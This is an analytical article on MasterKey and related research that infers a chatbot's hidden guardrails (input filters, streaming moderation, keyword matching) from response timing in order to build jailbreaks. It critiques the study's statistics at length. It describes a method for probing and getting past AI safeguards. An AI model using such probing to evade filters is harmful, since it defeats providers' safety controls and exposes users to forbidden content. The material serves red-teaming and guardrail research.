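# Automated jailbreak frameworks that infer chatbot defences from response times

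## Chatbot defences and what an outsider can observe

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to produce content its provider's rules forbid. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, but researchers have since built frameworks that write them automatically. A few of these frameworks first measure how long the chatbot takes to refuse various requests and infer from the delays what protections it has. *MASTERKEY* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presented a framework of the same name that worked this way against Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat.

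A chatbot combines a large language model (LLM) with software that connects the model to users. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Providers train the model to decline certain requests. Because that training sometimes fails, many also add guardrails, which are separate components that check prompts or answers and can block them.

Providers prohibit different things. Deng and colleagues read the usage policies of OpenAI, Bard, Bing Chat and the Chinese chatbot Ernie, and sorted the prohibitions into ten categories. Only four categories were both banned and enforced by all four providers: illegal uses, harmful or abusive content, violations of privacy and adult content. In the other categories, a chatbot's behaviour didn't always match the written policy. OpenAI's policy prohibited political campaigning, for example, but its chatbots answered the test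 questions on it. An outsider therefore can't infer a chatbot's defences from the published policy.

### One request, from prompt to reply

In a chatbot service with a full set of guardrails, an input filter checks each prompt before the model answers. If the filter labels the prompt unsafe, the service returns a refusal and the model never processes the request, as Yang, Wu and colleagues describe in *Peering Behind the Shield* (2025).

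*SoK* (2025), a survey of guardrails, distinguishes rule-based filters, which can be as simple as string matching, from trained classifiers and from filters that use a language model as the judge. Classifiers can detect more complex patterns than rules and handle unfamiliar jailbreaks better. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* for Azure OpenAI, its service for developers, describes filters that are mainly classifiers. They grade text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on a four-level severity scale.

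A prompt that passes the input filter reaches the model. The model may answer, or its safety training may lead it to refuse. The model generates a refusal of this kind, called a model refusal, token by token like any other text.

An output filter then checks the answer. Providers need one because a prompt that looks harmless can still produce a harmful answer. The simplest output filter checks the answer only once it is complete, so the service must either keep the user waiting or show the text immediately and risk having to withdraw it. Streaming moderation avoids much of this problem by checking the answer while the model is still writing and stopping it midway if necessary.

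Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, built a monitor that scores each new token in a chatbot's answer and ends the answer once the number of harmful tokens reaches a set threshold. On average, it needed the first 18% of an answer's tokens to perform about as well as filters that read the whole answer. Its F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, was above 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

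Judging a partial answer is still harder than judging a whole prompt. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) introduced StreamGuard, a single guardrail for both tasks, which scored 88.2 out of 100 on prompts and 81.9 on answers in progress. The two tasks use different material, so the gap is only a rough indication of the difference in difficulty.

Streaming moderation can look different to the user depending on its settings. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers two modes, described in *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. In the default mode, the service holds back each chunk of text until the guardrail has scanned it. In the other mode, the service sends chunks immediately while the scan runs in the background, so a user may read some forbidden text before the answer breaks off.

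For a service that runs its filters and model one after another, *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) expresses the total delay as the sum of the times taken by the prompt filter, the model and the response filter, plus the network delay of calling two external filters. It cites measurements of between 4 and 1,430 milliseconds per turn for different guard models. If the prompt filter blocks a prompt before the model starts, the sum no longer includes the time for the model or the response filter. The sum doesn't hold for streaming moderation, because the service checks the response while the model is still writing it.

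### The same sentence from two sources

The reply "I can't help with that" may be a model refusal or a guardrail block. The model writes a refusal in response to the particular request, while a block usually shows a stock message. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes a "blocked message" that the application's operator configures and that replaces the model's answer. The operator can use the same words the model might have used.

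Some products make the resemblance closer still. The software company Redpanda states in the documentation for its *Agentic Data Plane* that, for some callers, it delivers the blocked message in the format of an ordinary streamed answer and closes the stream normally. The receiving program then treats the message as the model's own reply. (When the caller is an AI agent, the same product returns an explicit error.)

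Developers who connect to a model through its programming interface, or API, can often see more than this. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Handle streaming refusals*, separates three cases:

| What happened | What the developer receives |
| --- | --- |
| A classifier stopped the answer during streaming | A reply whose stop reason is "refusal", with a policy category |
| The input failed a validation check | An error code |
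| The model itself declined | Ordinary text |

Microsoft likewise returns an error for a blocked prompt and marks a blocked answer as filtered. Billing can differ too, since AWS charges for the model's work when a guardrail blocks the answer but not when it blocks the prompt. But the chatbot's developer decides how much of this to pass on to users, who may see only a stock message.

That person has black-box access, meaning they can send requests and observe responses but cannot see the system's internals. An attacker with only this access learns very little from a generic refusal. Getting past a classifier can require quite different techniques from getting past a model's safety training, as Hackett and Garraghan point out in *Behind the Refusal* (2026), a study of how to tell the two kinds of refusal apart from outside. Their company Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI, adds in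 an article on the research, also titled *Behind the Refusal* (2026), that an attacker who misidentifies the defence keeps altering prompts to defeat one that did not cause the refusal.

Similarly, an outside auditor can't tell whether a guardrail works by counting refusals, because the model behind it may also refuse. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, placed different guardrails in front of the same model and sent 100 harmful requests through each setup, in a format that one guardrail could read and another could not. The two systems looked almost equally safe, with 100 and 91 responses judged to be refusals. But the guardrail that could read the format produced 99 of the 100 refusals in its system, while all 91 in the other system came from the model.

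Whether a refusal comes from the guardrail or the model matters once somebody changes the model. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a model that refused such requests much less often. Without any guardrail, 60% of the attacks succeeded. The guardrail that could read the requests cut this to 2%, while two that could not left it at 59% and 61%. An auditor who had credited one of those two with the first model's refusals would have approved a component that contributed nothing. The researchers could easily tell guardrail blocks from model refusals because they ran the guardrails themselves and knew the exact wording of the block message, which an outsider usually doesn't know.

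An answer can reach the user without a guardrail having checked it. If Microsoft's filter is down or can't finish in time, the request goes through unfiltered. The developer can find a notice of this in the response data, but someone who sees only the text of the answer can't tell.

### Learning from a delay

Attackers faced a similar lack of feedback from ordinary websites long before chatbots existed. Many websites keep their information in a database and query it in a language called SQL. If a site carelessly pastes a visitor's input into its queries, the visitor can add commands of their own, an attack known as SQL injection. Often the site displays nothing useful in return, perhaps only a generic error page. The attacker must then work blind, asking the database true-or-false questions and finding an indirect way to read the answers, as the security foundation OWASP explains in *Blind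 SQL Injection*. In *Time-Based Blind SQL Injection with Heavy Queries*, Alonso traces the first references to such blind attacks to a June 2002 paper by Chris Anley.

Time-based blind SQL injection uses delay as the indirect signal. For example, a library website might show every visitor the same "Thank you" page, normally within half a second. An attacker who wants to know whether the catalogue lists more than 10,000 books slips in an instruction that amounts to "if it does, wait ten seconds before replying". The answer is yes if the page takes ten and a half seconds to appear, and no if it takes the usual half second.

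Each such question yields one bit of information, but an attacker can ask thousands. OWASP describes how an attacker can work out a hidden name or password by asking about one letter at a time. The delay has to be long enough to stand out, since a database's response time also varies with its load.

Deng and colleagues saw a parallel with chatbots. A chatbot that gives the same curt refusal to every forbidden request resembles the library's "Thank you" page, but its timing may still reveal where processing stopped. An almost immediate refusal suggests that something intervened before the model had written much, while one that takes as long as a long answer suggests that the model wrote at length and a filter discarded the result. Security researchers call this a timing side channel, a leak of information through how long a system takes to respond.

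Response times are harder to interpret for a chatbot than for a database. The database attacker orders a pause and chooses its length, so a ten-second wait has one obvious explanation. Somebody testing a chatbot can only ask for a longer or shorter answer, relying on the model to take more time to write more text. The model may not keep to the requested length, and the servers may be busy. A quick refusal is also ambiguous, because a model that declines in one short sentence finishes quickly too. Timing a chatbot therefore takes repeated measurements and a baseline of ordinary answers.

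### The origin of MasterKey

Gelei Deng and Yi Liu of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore led the MasterKey project, with colleagues there and at universities in Australia, China and the United States. They released a preprint in July 2023 and presented the work at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in February 2024. The first part of MasterKey uses response times to infer a chatbot's hidden filters, and the second trains a language model to write jailbreaks.

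The project grew out of a puzzling result. Deng and colleagues collected 85 existing jailbreak prompts and tried them on four chatbots. The prompts succeeded 21.12% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 7.13% on GPT-4, the two OpenAI models then behind ChatGPT, but only 0.40% of the time on Bard and 0.63% on Bing Chat. (They counted an attempt as successful if the chatbot tried to answer the forbidden question, whether or not the answer was accurate.)

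The experiment as described involved 68,000 queries, or 4,250 for each chatbot in each category of forbidden content, but these percentages match the published success counts only if the number was 1,700. Using the larger number would lower every rate by the same proportion, so the contrast between the chatbots would remain, but the absolute rates are less certain than they appear.

When refusing a request, OpenAI's models named the policy it violated and elaborated when asked, while Bard and Bing Chat said only that they could not help. Deng and colleagues took the low success rates as a sign that these two services had protections beyond the model. Because the refusals gave no explanation, they studied response times instead. They modelled a chatbot as a generator that writes answers and a moderator that may intervene. They wanted to find out whether the moderator checked prompts, answers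 in progress or finished answers, and whether it looked for particular words or for meaning. Their tests compare the time each refusal takes with the time a normal answer takes.

MasterKey's method is sometimes called "temporal", which can mislead because it measures seconds within a single response, not changes in a chatbot's defences over months. A provider could alter its filters the day after a test, and nobody could tell from the earlier measurements. Microsoft renamed Bing Chat as Copilot in late 2023, Google renamed Bard as Gemini in early 2024, and both companies have since rebuilt the services, so MasterKey's findings about their filters are now historical.

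## Why response time reveals how much text was generated

MasterKey's timing tests work only if a chatbot takes longer to write a longer answer. A simple model of that relation is:

T = a + b·n + noise

T is the time between sending a request and receiving the complete reply, and n is the number of tokens the model generates. The fixed overhead, a, is the time a request takes regardless of the answer's length, for example to cross the network, wait for a free processor and pass through an input filter. The time per token, b, is the time each token adds. The noise is all other variation in response time.

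Anyone who has estimated a service's fixed delay and its time per token can use the response time to calculate how much text the model generated. That amount includes any text the service then withheld, so researchers can use timing to locate filters.

### Why the relation is roughly linear

A model handles a request in two phases, as Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie explain in *Time Will Tell* (2024). It first processes the whole prompt, largely in parallel, and produces the first token of the answer. It then generates the remaining tokens one at a time, because each depends on those before it. An answer of 200 tokens therefore takes about twice as many steps as an answer of 100. The first phase is usually short enough to treat as part of the fixed overhead.

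Later steps take slightly longer because the model has to take account of all the text so far for each new token. Servers limit the increase by storing intermediate results for earlier tokens instead of computing them again. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, treat the work of generating text as linear in the number of steps. *When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026) reports a check on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with one request running at a time on a single graphics processor (GPU). For long outputs, generation time grew roughly in proportion to the number of tokens and was usually much longer than the time spent on the prompt.

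When a service streams its answer, a user can estimate a from the wait for the first token and b from the pace of the text after that. When the service delivers the answer all at once, the user can measure only the total response time.

### MasterKey's calibration

Deng and colleagues tested the relation between response time and answer length before relying on it. They took five harmless questions from OpenAI's published examples and asked four services to answer them in 50, 100, 150 or 200 tokens. They recorded each answer's length and response time. The services kept fairly close to the requested lengths, averaging 49 to 68 tokens when asked for 50 and 199 to 232 when asked for 200.

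| Service | Mean time, 50 tokens requested | Mean time, 200 tokens requested | Approximate time per token | Correlation of length and time | Variation in time that length explains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.8 s | 9.4 s | 0.020 s | 0.567 | 32% |
| GPT-4 | 7.8 s | 24.3 s | 0.110 s | 0.838 | 70% |
| Bard | 3.3 s | 8.5 s | 0.033 s | 0.762 | 58% |
| Bing Chat | 10.1 s | 18.5 s | 0.057 s | 0.465 | 22% |

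The correlation is Pearson's coefficient, which is 1 if all the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relation. Its square is the share of the variation in response time explained by a straight-line fit. Deng and colleagues called the correlation strong for all four services. That is fair for GPT-4, but length left 78% of the variation unexplained on Bing Chat, one of the two services whose filters they later investigated.

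The correlations are also imprecise. The published significance levels (the probability of getting so large a correlation by chance) are consistent with about 20 measurements for GPT-3.5, one for each question at each length, and about 40 for Bing Chat. With 20 measurements, the true correlation for GPT-3.5 could plausibly be between about 0.17 and 0.81.

Bard's average response times fit the linear model reasonably well. Its answers averaged about 68 tokens in 3.3 seconds at the shortest setting and about 224 tokens in 8.5 seconds at the longest. The extra 155 or so tokens took 5.2 seconds, or roughly 0.033 seconds each. At that rate, generating 68 tokens takes 2.3 seconds, which leaves a fixed overhead of about one second. The model then predicts 4.8 seconds for 112 tokens and 6.4 seconds for 161, compared with measured averages of 5.5 and 7.3 seconds.

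The line relating response time to length is much less reliable for a single reply. If Bard took five seconds, the line implies about 120 tokens. But the standard deviation for answers of roughly that length was 2.5 seconds, equivalent to about 75 tokens in either direction.

### How many measurements a comparison needs

A tester can reduce the effect of noise by repeating each request and comparing averages. The smaller the difference is relative to the noise, the more repetitions the tester needs. On Bing Chat, requests for 150 and 200 tokens took 15.4 and 18.5 seconds on average, a difference of 3.1 seconds, with a standard deviation near 5.6 seconds.

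A conventional test accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and aims for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of measurements needed in each group, m, is then approximately:

m = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. For Bing Chat, the formula gives about 51 measurements per group, so the tester would need just over 100 requests to tell 150-token replies from 200-token replies.

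Because the ratio is squared, halving the difference quadruples the number of measurements needed. Larger differences take fewer measurements to detect. Fewer than ten per group would be enough to distinguish 50 tokens from 200 on Bing Chat, or 150 from 200 on GPT-4, where the noise was smaller and each token took longer. Timing is therefore better for telling whether a model wrote almost nothing or a full answer than for finding exactly where it stopped.

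The formula assumes that the errors are independent, which they often aren't. If a tester sends all the short requests in the morning and all the long ones in the afternoon, the measured difference also includes any change in how busy the servers were. Repetition doesn't remove that error, but alternating the two kinds of request reduces it because both then meet similar conditions.

Zhang and colleagues at the University of Toronto found that much of the noise in response times comes from the service, not the model. On models they ran on their own machine, the correlation between token count and time was at least 0.987. On GPT-4o, which they reached over OpenAI's API, it was 0.370, so length explained about 14% of the variation. Even after they excluded extreme values, GPT-4o's time per token varied more than twofold, while network delay varied by about 30%, so most of the noise evidently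 arose on OpenAI's side.

The researchers, who wanted to infer private information about other users' requests, partly compensated for the noise by sending extra requests every minute. These tracked the current overhead and time per token, using the median of the last five readings. In one experiment, GPT-4o sorted texts into two classes and explained its choice, and its explanations tended to be longer for one class. The researchers identified the class 74.7% of the time from response times alone. Response times can therefore carry a useful signal even when the correlation in the raw data is weak, provided the tester also measures the noise.

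### How much shorter refusals are

MasterKey's calibration used ordinary answers. Whether timing can also reveal a refusal depends on how much shorter refusals are, and a much larger dataset now helps measure this. For *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, presented at NDSS in 2026, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues collected more than 700,000 replies to sensitive questions from 15 models, querying from 12 countries. Among the models they reached online, moderated answers had a median length of 398 characters, against 906 for the rest, and a median response time of 3.29 seconds, against 6.00. The median length was 56% lower but the median time only 45% lower, as one would expect if every reply takes some fixed time regardless of its length.

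The researchers suggest that the quicker replies may reflect early filtering, though short answers from the model itself would also be quick. The study's "moderated" category includes evasive replies, partial answers and helpline referrals as well as outright refusals.

Response times for moderated and unmoderated answers overlapped considerably. Their cumulative distributions differed by at most 32 percentage points, so the best single cut-off would correctly classify only about 66% of an even mix, compared with 50% for guessing. Separate cut-offs for each model would probably do better, because speeds differed so much. Claude 3.5 Haiku took 4.44 seconds on average, while the online version of DeepSeek took 24.59. Location also mattered, with DeepSeek averaging almost 50 seconds from Turkey.

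Models also have different styles of refusal, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* after sending 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and classifying the refusals. Most models justified their refusals on ethical grounds, and when they softened a refusal, they mainly offered or provided a safer alternative. The study classified content, not length, but an explanation and an alternative usually take more words than a bare "I can't help with that". At Bard's 2023 speed, a refusal of 15 tokens would take about 1.5 seconds and one of 200 tokens about 7.7 seconds, as long as an ordinary answer of that length.

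In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (November 2026), Song, Cao and colleagues tried to detect refusals by a model running on the same server as the attacker but on a different GPU. The attacker timed its own reads from the server's main memory. These slowed slightly while the model was generating text, so the attacker learned how long each answer took without sending the model any requests. This avoids network delay, but the attacker must be on the same server, and enough data must move between the model's GPU and main memory.

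The researchers scored the results by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on refusals and on answers, for which guessing scores 0.5:

| Model | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.955, over 44 prompts |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.65 and 0.82 in two runs; a third run failed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No better than chance in one run; two others failed |
| Mistral-7B | No signal |

Mistral-7B refused only 2 of 22 prompts and answered the rest at full length, so there was no difference in duration to detect. The attacker's method also failed on Llama-3.1-8B. Answers took 90 to 120 seconds longer than refusals, but the method had trouble identifying where one answer ended and the next began. It also merged requests that were a second or less apart, which would be a serious problem on a busy server. A usable signal therefore requires a model that refuses briefly and a way to time each reply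 separately.

### What weakens the signal in current services

Chatbot services have changed a lot since MasterKey's measurements in 2023. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of companies that host open models, lists influences on total response time that include input length, queuing, batching and network delay as well as output length. Most of these other factors alter a or b, and can do so from one request to the next.

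**Server load and batching.** A server uses its GPU more efficiently by generating text for many users at once, in a batch, but this slows each user's answer. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, measured the effect by sending bursts of 8 or 56 simultaneous requests to Qwen3-8B on one GPU. For long answers, the larger bursts raised the average wait for the first token from 1.95 to 9.33 seconds and doubled the time per token from 28 to 56 milliseconds. Both a and b therefore depended on how many other requests the server was handling.

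Server load can easily change response time by more than the difference between a refusal and an answer. With 56 requests running, seven-token replies took 14.2 seconds on average. On the quieter server, the model could have written more than 400 tokens in that time. Commercial providers spread their load over many GPUs, so their users may see smaller swings.

Response times do vary widely on some commercial services, however. In *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025), Bian, Yan and colleagues sent the same questions to several services every hour for five days, with the output limited to 512 tokens. The slowest reply from Llama 3.1 405B took 449.89 seconds and the fastest took 6.50, a 69-fold difference. The standard deviation of response times was 3.71% of the mean for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 36.81% for GPT-4o and 135.21% for Llama 3.1 70B.

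By the sample-size formula above, detecting a 20% difference in average response time would take only one measurement per group for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but about 53 for GPT-4o and about 720 for Llama 3.1 70B. The Llama figure is only a rough guide because a few extreme delays can dominate such a wide spread. A tester could limit their influence by comparing medians. Still, a timing method that is practical on one service could be hopeless on another. Response times can also depend on what the customer pays. In the same study, OpenAI's priority service cut GPT-4o's average time from 9.39 to 5.08 seconds and made it steadier.

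When prompts begin with exactly the same text, such as a chatbot's standing instructions, prompt caching lets the server store its work on that text and reuse it. This shortens the wait for the first token, as *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) explains, but not the time taken to generate each later token. In *Don't Break the Cache* (2026), caching cut the wait for the first token by 22.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30.9% for GPT-4o.

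Caching can distort the results of a tester who repeats one prompt to average out the noise, because the first request may be slower than the repetitions. A semantic cache causes a bigger problem. It returns a stored answer whenever a new question has a similar meaning to an earlier one, without running the model, so the tester can't infer the answer's length from the response time. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) cites tests in which such a cache made replies two to ten times faster.

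In speculative decoding, a small, fast model (or a similar shortcut) proposes the next few tokens and the main model checks them together. The main model discards wrong proposals but produces several tokens in a single step when the proposals are right, so the time per token depends on how predictable the text is.

In *Speculative Decoding*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested several versions of the technique on a widely used serving system. The share of accepted tokens varied within an answer, between requests and between types of task. The speed-up also shrank as the server got busier, falling from 1.73 times at a batch size of 1 to 1.21 times at 128 for one method on a set of school mathematics problems. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the speed-up also depends on the model's randomness setting and the lengths of the context and output.

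A stock refusal may be easier to predict than an unusual answer. If so, refusals would have fewer tokens and take less time per token, and a tester using the b of ordinary answers would underestimate the length of refusals. Liu and colleagues did not test refusals, so this remains a guess. They found that answer length varied even when the prompts were identical and the model always picked its most likely next token. Without speculative decoding, the average length for one set of prompts ranged from 674 to 737 tokens depending on the batch size, because of tiny differences in the arithmetic.

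Hidden reasoning is probably the most serious complication for anyone repeating MasterKey's tests today. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) reports that most major providers return only the answer, sometimes with a summary of the reasoning, and shows an example with 2,624 reasoning tokens. The model T = a + b·n can still hold, but n now includes tokens that the user never sees, even when no filter has intervened.

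The number of hidden tokens is hard to predict. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested models on a graduate economics exam, and one model generated several hundred tokens of hidden reasoning before replying with a single number. Some models with a reputation for reasoning used no hidden tokens on a plain request, while others used many thousands.

Barazandeh and colleagues measured how reasoning affected response time, using questions that needed only a short answer accepting or rejecting a laboratory sample. Claude Haiku 5.5 took a median of 0.88 seconds with reasoning switched off and 2.06 seconds with it on. For stronger models that reasoned before answering, response time depended heavily on difficulty. The median rose from 2.8 seconds on easy questions to 7.8 seconds on hard ones for Claude Opus 5.5, and from 1.3 to 10.2 seconds for Claude Fable 5.1, although the visible answers did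 not get longer.

A model may reason at length about whether to refuse and then decline in one sentence. From outside, that delay would resemble the time a model takes to write a long answer that an output filter then discards. A developer can correct for this using the API's count of reasoning tokens, but someone using the chatbot through its website usually can't see that count.

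## How MasterKey inferred the filters of Bard and Bing Chat

MasterKey's simplified model of a chatbot had a generator and a moderator. The generator certainly existed, but Deng and colleagues acknowledged in their conference slides that the moderator was an assumption. They used timing tests on Bard and Bing Chat to find out whether the moderator checked prompts, answers in progress or finished answers, and whether it matched particular words.

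### What each design would do to response times

Each baseline prompt contained two harmless questions. The researchers asked for two answers of equal length, totalling 50, 100, 150 or 200 tokens, and recorded how long the services took.

The researchers then paired a harmless request with one that clearly broke the rules. They combined five harmless questions with four existing jailbreak templates to make 20 test prompts, and ran these with the harmless answer set to each of the same four lengths. The forbidden request came last in one test and first in the other.

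The order matters because a model usually handles requests in the order they appear. Suppose a service needs one second to start and ten seconds to write the harmless answer. An input filter reads the whole prompt before the model starts, so it would block either version after about a second. A filter that reads only complete answers would let the model finish, so the refusal would arrive after 11 seconds or more in both cases.

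With streaming moderation, the order of the requests would change the response time. If the forbidden request came last, the model would write the whole harmless answer before it produced anything to block, so the refusal would take a little over 11 seconds. If the forbidden request came first, the filter could stop the model after a second or two.

| Design | Forbidden request last | Forbidden request first |
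| --- | --- | --- |
| Input filter | Almost immediate refusal | Almost immediate refusal |
| Output filter that reads complete answers | Baseline time or longer | Baseline time or longer |
| Streaming moderation | About the baseline time | Far below the baseline |

In a third test, Deng and colleagues checked for keyword matching. They asked the model about a harmless subject but told it to include a prohibited word at a set position in its answer. If a filter stops the model as soon as the word appears, the response time should be proportional to the word's position. They assumed that a semantic filter, which judges meaning, might need more of the sentence and would stop the model later.

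### The measured times

The table gives the average response times in seconds.

| Service and length | Baseline | Forbidden request last | Forbidden request first | Keyword test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bard, 50 tokens | 3.4 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| Bard, 100 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| Bard, 150 | 7.8 | 8.3 | 1.4 | 8.2 |
| Bard, 200 | 10.5 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 11.9 |
| Bing Chat, 50 | 10.1 | 13.2 | 4.4 | 12.6 |
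| Bing Chat, 100 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 4.7 | 15.2 |
| Bing Chat, 150 | 17.0 | 16.8 | 4.5 | 18.5 |
| Bing Chat, 200 | 20.2 | 21.6 | 4.9 | 22.1 |

Deng and colleagues used a z-test to compare each test average with the baseline. A z-score is the difference between two averages divided by its standard error, the amount chance would typically shift that difference. Here a negative score means the test replies were slower. A score above about 2 or below about -2 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time.

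The researchers then averaged the results over both services and all four lengths:

| Test | Mean z-score | Mean p-value | Conclusion drawn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forbidden request last | -1.46 | 0.34 | No input filter |
| Forbidden request first | 29.48 | Below 0.01 | Streaming moderation |
| Keyword | -2.45 | 0.07 | Keyword matching, alongside semantic analysis |

MasterKey words most of these conclusions cautiously. It says the services "likely" checked answers rather than prompts and "seem to" monitor answers during generation, and it calls the whole account an approximation that might not match the real design. It is less careful about input filtering, stating outright that neither service had it. The researchers relied on this claim when they designed their first jailbreak prompt.

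### Averaging the p-values

Vovk and Wang (2012) explain in *Combining p-values via averaging* that an average of several p-values is not itself a p-value. When there is no real difference, a valid p-value falls below 0.05 at most 5% of the time, but a plain average can do so more often. Doubling the average makes it valid, however the tests are related. For MasterKey, the doubled averages are 0.68 with the forbidden request last and 0.15 for the keyword test.

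Those figures are valid but insensitive, because a single large p-value keeps the average high. In the keyword test, seven of the eight comparisons were significant at the 5% level. The exception was Bard at 150 tokens, with a p-value of 0.56. That value alone adds 0.07 to the average of the eight, which is nearly all of the published average. Even if the other seven had been almost zero, the result would still have looked insignificant.

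The Bonferroni method, which Vovk and Wang also describe, suits such a case better. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. With the published z-scores, the result is far below 0.001 both for the keyword test and for the test with the forbidden request last, in which three of the eight comparisons were individually significant. So on the published figures, response times in both tests differed from the baseline for at least some lengths.

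Averaging the z-scores is also a problem because positive and negative scores cancel. Even so, the averages are stronger evidence of a difference than they look. If nothing differed and the eight comparisons were independent, their mean z-score would fall between about -0.7 and 0.7 in 95% of experiments. Both -1.46 and -2.45 are well outside that range.

However, these tests may overstate the significance of the differences. Deng and colleagues do not give the number of replies behind each average, but the large z-scores imply about 200, which is what 20 prompts repeated ten times would produce. Ten replies to one prompt are less informative than replies to ten different prompts, because a prompt that happens to be slow will be slow each time. If only 20 of the 200 count as independent, about two of the 16 comparisons in these two tests remain significant, both narrowly. The effective number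 of independent replies is probably between 20 and 200.

Three of the 24 published z-scores also have the wrong sign for the averages beside them. For example, when the forbidden request came last, Bard's 200-token replies were faster than the baseline but have a negative score. Correcting the signs changes the two average z-scores only slightly, to about -1.06 and -2.60.

The z-tests therefore can't show whether the small differences are real. The size and direction of the differences are more useful, because the competing designs would produce very different response times.

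### Was there an input filter?

An insignificant result wouldn't have shown that the times were the same, since a noisy enough experiment can miss a real difference. But Deng and colleagues only needed to show that refusals were slower than an input filter would make them. On Bard, an input filter should have produced refusals in about a second, and the measured average at 200 tokens was 10.1 seconds. In all three significant differences, the test replies were slower than the baseline, whereas an input filter would have made them faster.

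The response times put a rough limit on how many of the prompts such a filter could have blocked. If a blocked request on Bard took 1.3 seconds and any other took the baseline 10.5, every 10% of requests blocked would lower the average by 0.92 seconds. With 200 independent replies in each group, the 95% confidence interval allows a fall of up to about 1.2 seconds, so the filter could have immediately blocked at most about 13% of the requests. With 20 independent replies, the limit is about a third.

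The comparison between the two orders is stronger evidence. An input filter receives both requests whichever comes first, so it should normally reach the same verdict. Yet Bard took 10.1 seconds when the forbidden request came last and 1.3 seconds when it came first. An input filter that blocks immediately would not produce that difference unless it was unusually sensitive to word order.

The tests thus make it unlikely that an input filter promptly blocked most of these prompts, but they do not rule out that either service had one. A filter might have classified the prompts as acceptable, particularly as jailbreak templates are designed to disguise a request, or it might have flagged a prompt without stopping the model.

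Deng and colleagues considered the second possibility, noting that their test would fail if a service kept writing after it detected a forbidden prompt. They called this a poor design that wastes computing power, and ruled it out based on their later results, presumably the quick refusals when the forbidden request came first. Those refusals show that something kept the reply short, but not that a flag on the prompt would have done so.

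Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a description of the service's safeguards last updated in April of that year, contradicts MasterKey's conclusion about Bing Chat. It lists classifiers that flag potentially harmful content in search queries, chat prompts and generated responses, as well as additional prompt classifiers for new features such as chat. Microsoft was therefore checking prompts three months before the MasterKey preprint.

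The same document suggests why a timing test might miss this. A flag could lead Bing to withhold the generated content, change the subject or redirect the user to ordinary search. If Bing generates an answer before withholding it, the user waits for the full generation time, as with an output filter. Microsoft does not specify which kind of flag led to which response, so this is only a possible explanation. Microsoft also reported changing the service daily during the preview, so the classifiers may have worked differently by the time of the tests.

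Zhang and colleagues, who distinguished guardrails' refusals from the model's in their comparison, are careful about a similar inference. A guardrail that fails to block a request may never have received the offending content, or may have received it and not acted. They could tell which had happened for two of their guardrails because they ran the software themselves and knew that it accepted only text. They make no such claim for a guardrail run by another company. Deng and colleagues were also testing systems run by other companies, Bard and Bing Chat.

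### The extra check for input filtering

The paper presented at NDSS includes a check that was not in an earlier version. It covers the case of a service that filters both prompts and answers. Deng and colleagues asked a question that mentioned a prohibited subject but allowed only a harmless one-word answer. An output filter would find nothing harmful to block, so any block would have to come from an input filter. The chatbots consistently answered "no", and no filter blocked them.

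This design is sensible because it separates the content of the prompt from that of the answer and doesn't depend on small differences in timing. The result is good evidence against an input filter that rejects any prompt containing an explicit word on its list, at least for the word tested.

It is much weaker evidence against a trained classifier. The published example is a question about whether the chatbot knows of a certain kind of website, which many classifiers would reasonably label harmless. A filter that allows a mild question may still block a request for instructions to commit a crime. To test for a classifier, the researchers would have needed prompts severe enough to trigger one but with harmless one-word answers. They give one example and don't report how many such questions they asked.

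The answer "No" is also ambiguous. It may have been a refusal to discuss the subject, produced by the model's safety training. The conclusion about the filter would still hold, since the prompt evidently reached the model. But throughout these experiments, the model could also refuse forbidden requests independently of the filter.

### What caused the sharp fall

When the forbidden request came first, response times fell by too much to dismiss on statistical grounds. Bard's average dropped from 10.5 seconds to 1.3 at 200 tokens, and Bing Chat's from 20.2 to 4.9. Even with only 20 independent replies per condition, the smallest of the eight z-scores would be about 6.

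The short replies also took about the same time whatever length the researchers requested, with Bard averaging between 1.1 and 1.4 seconds at all four lengths. This would be expected under streaming moderation, because the service would have stopped before reaching the harmless answer, whose length the researchers were varying. A filter that waits for complete answers can't explain the fall in response time if the model wrote both answers in full.

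The model may instead have declined the whole prompt in one short sentence, with no filter involved. Bard's baseline times imply a fixed overhead of about 1.0 second plus 0.047 seconds per token, so a reply in 1.1 to 1.4 seconds leaves time for roughly two to nine tokens, about the length of "I can't help with that."

The spread of the times is also consistent with this. At 200 tokens, the standard deviation of Bard's response times was 4.1 seconds in the baseline and 0.2 seconds when the forbidden request came first. A short stock phrase always takes nearly the same time. A streaming filter would have had to stop the model at almost the same early point each time, which is possible if the first few words triggered it.

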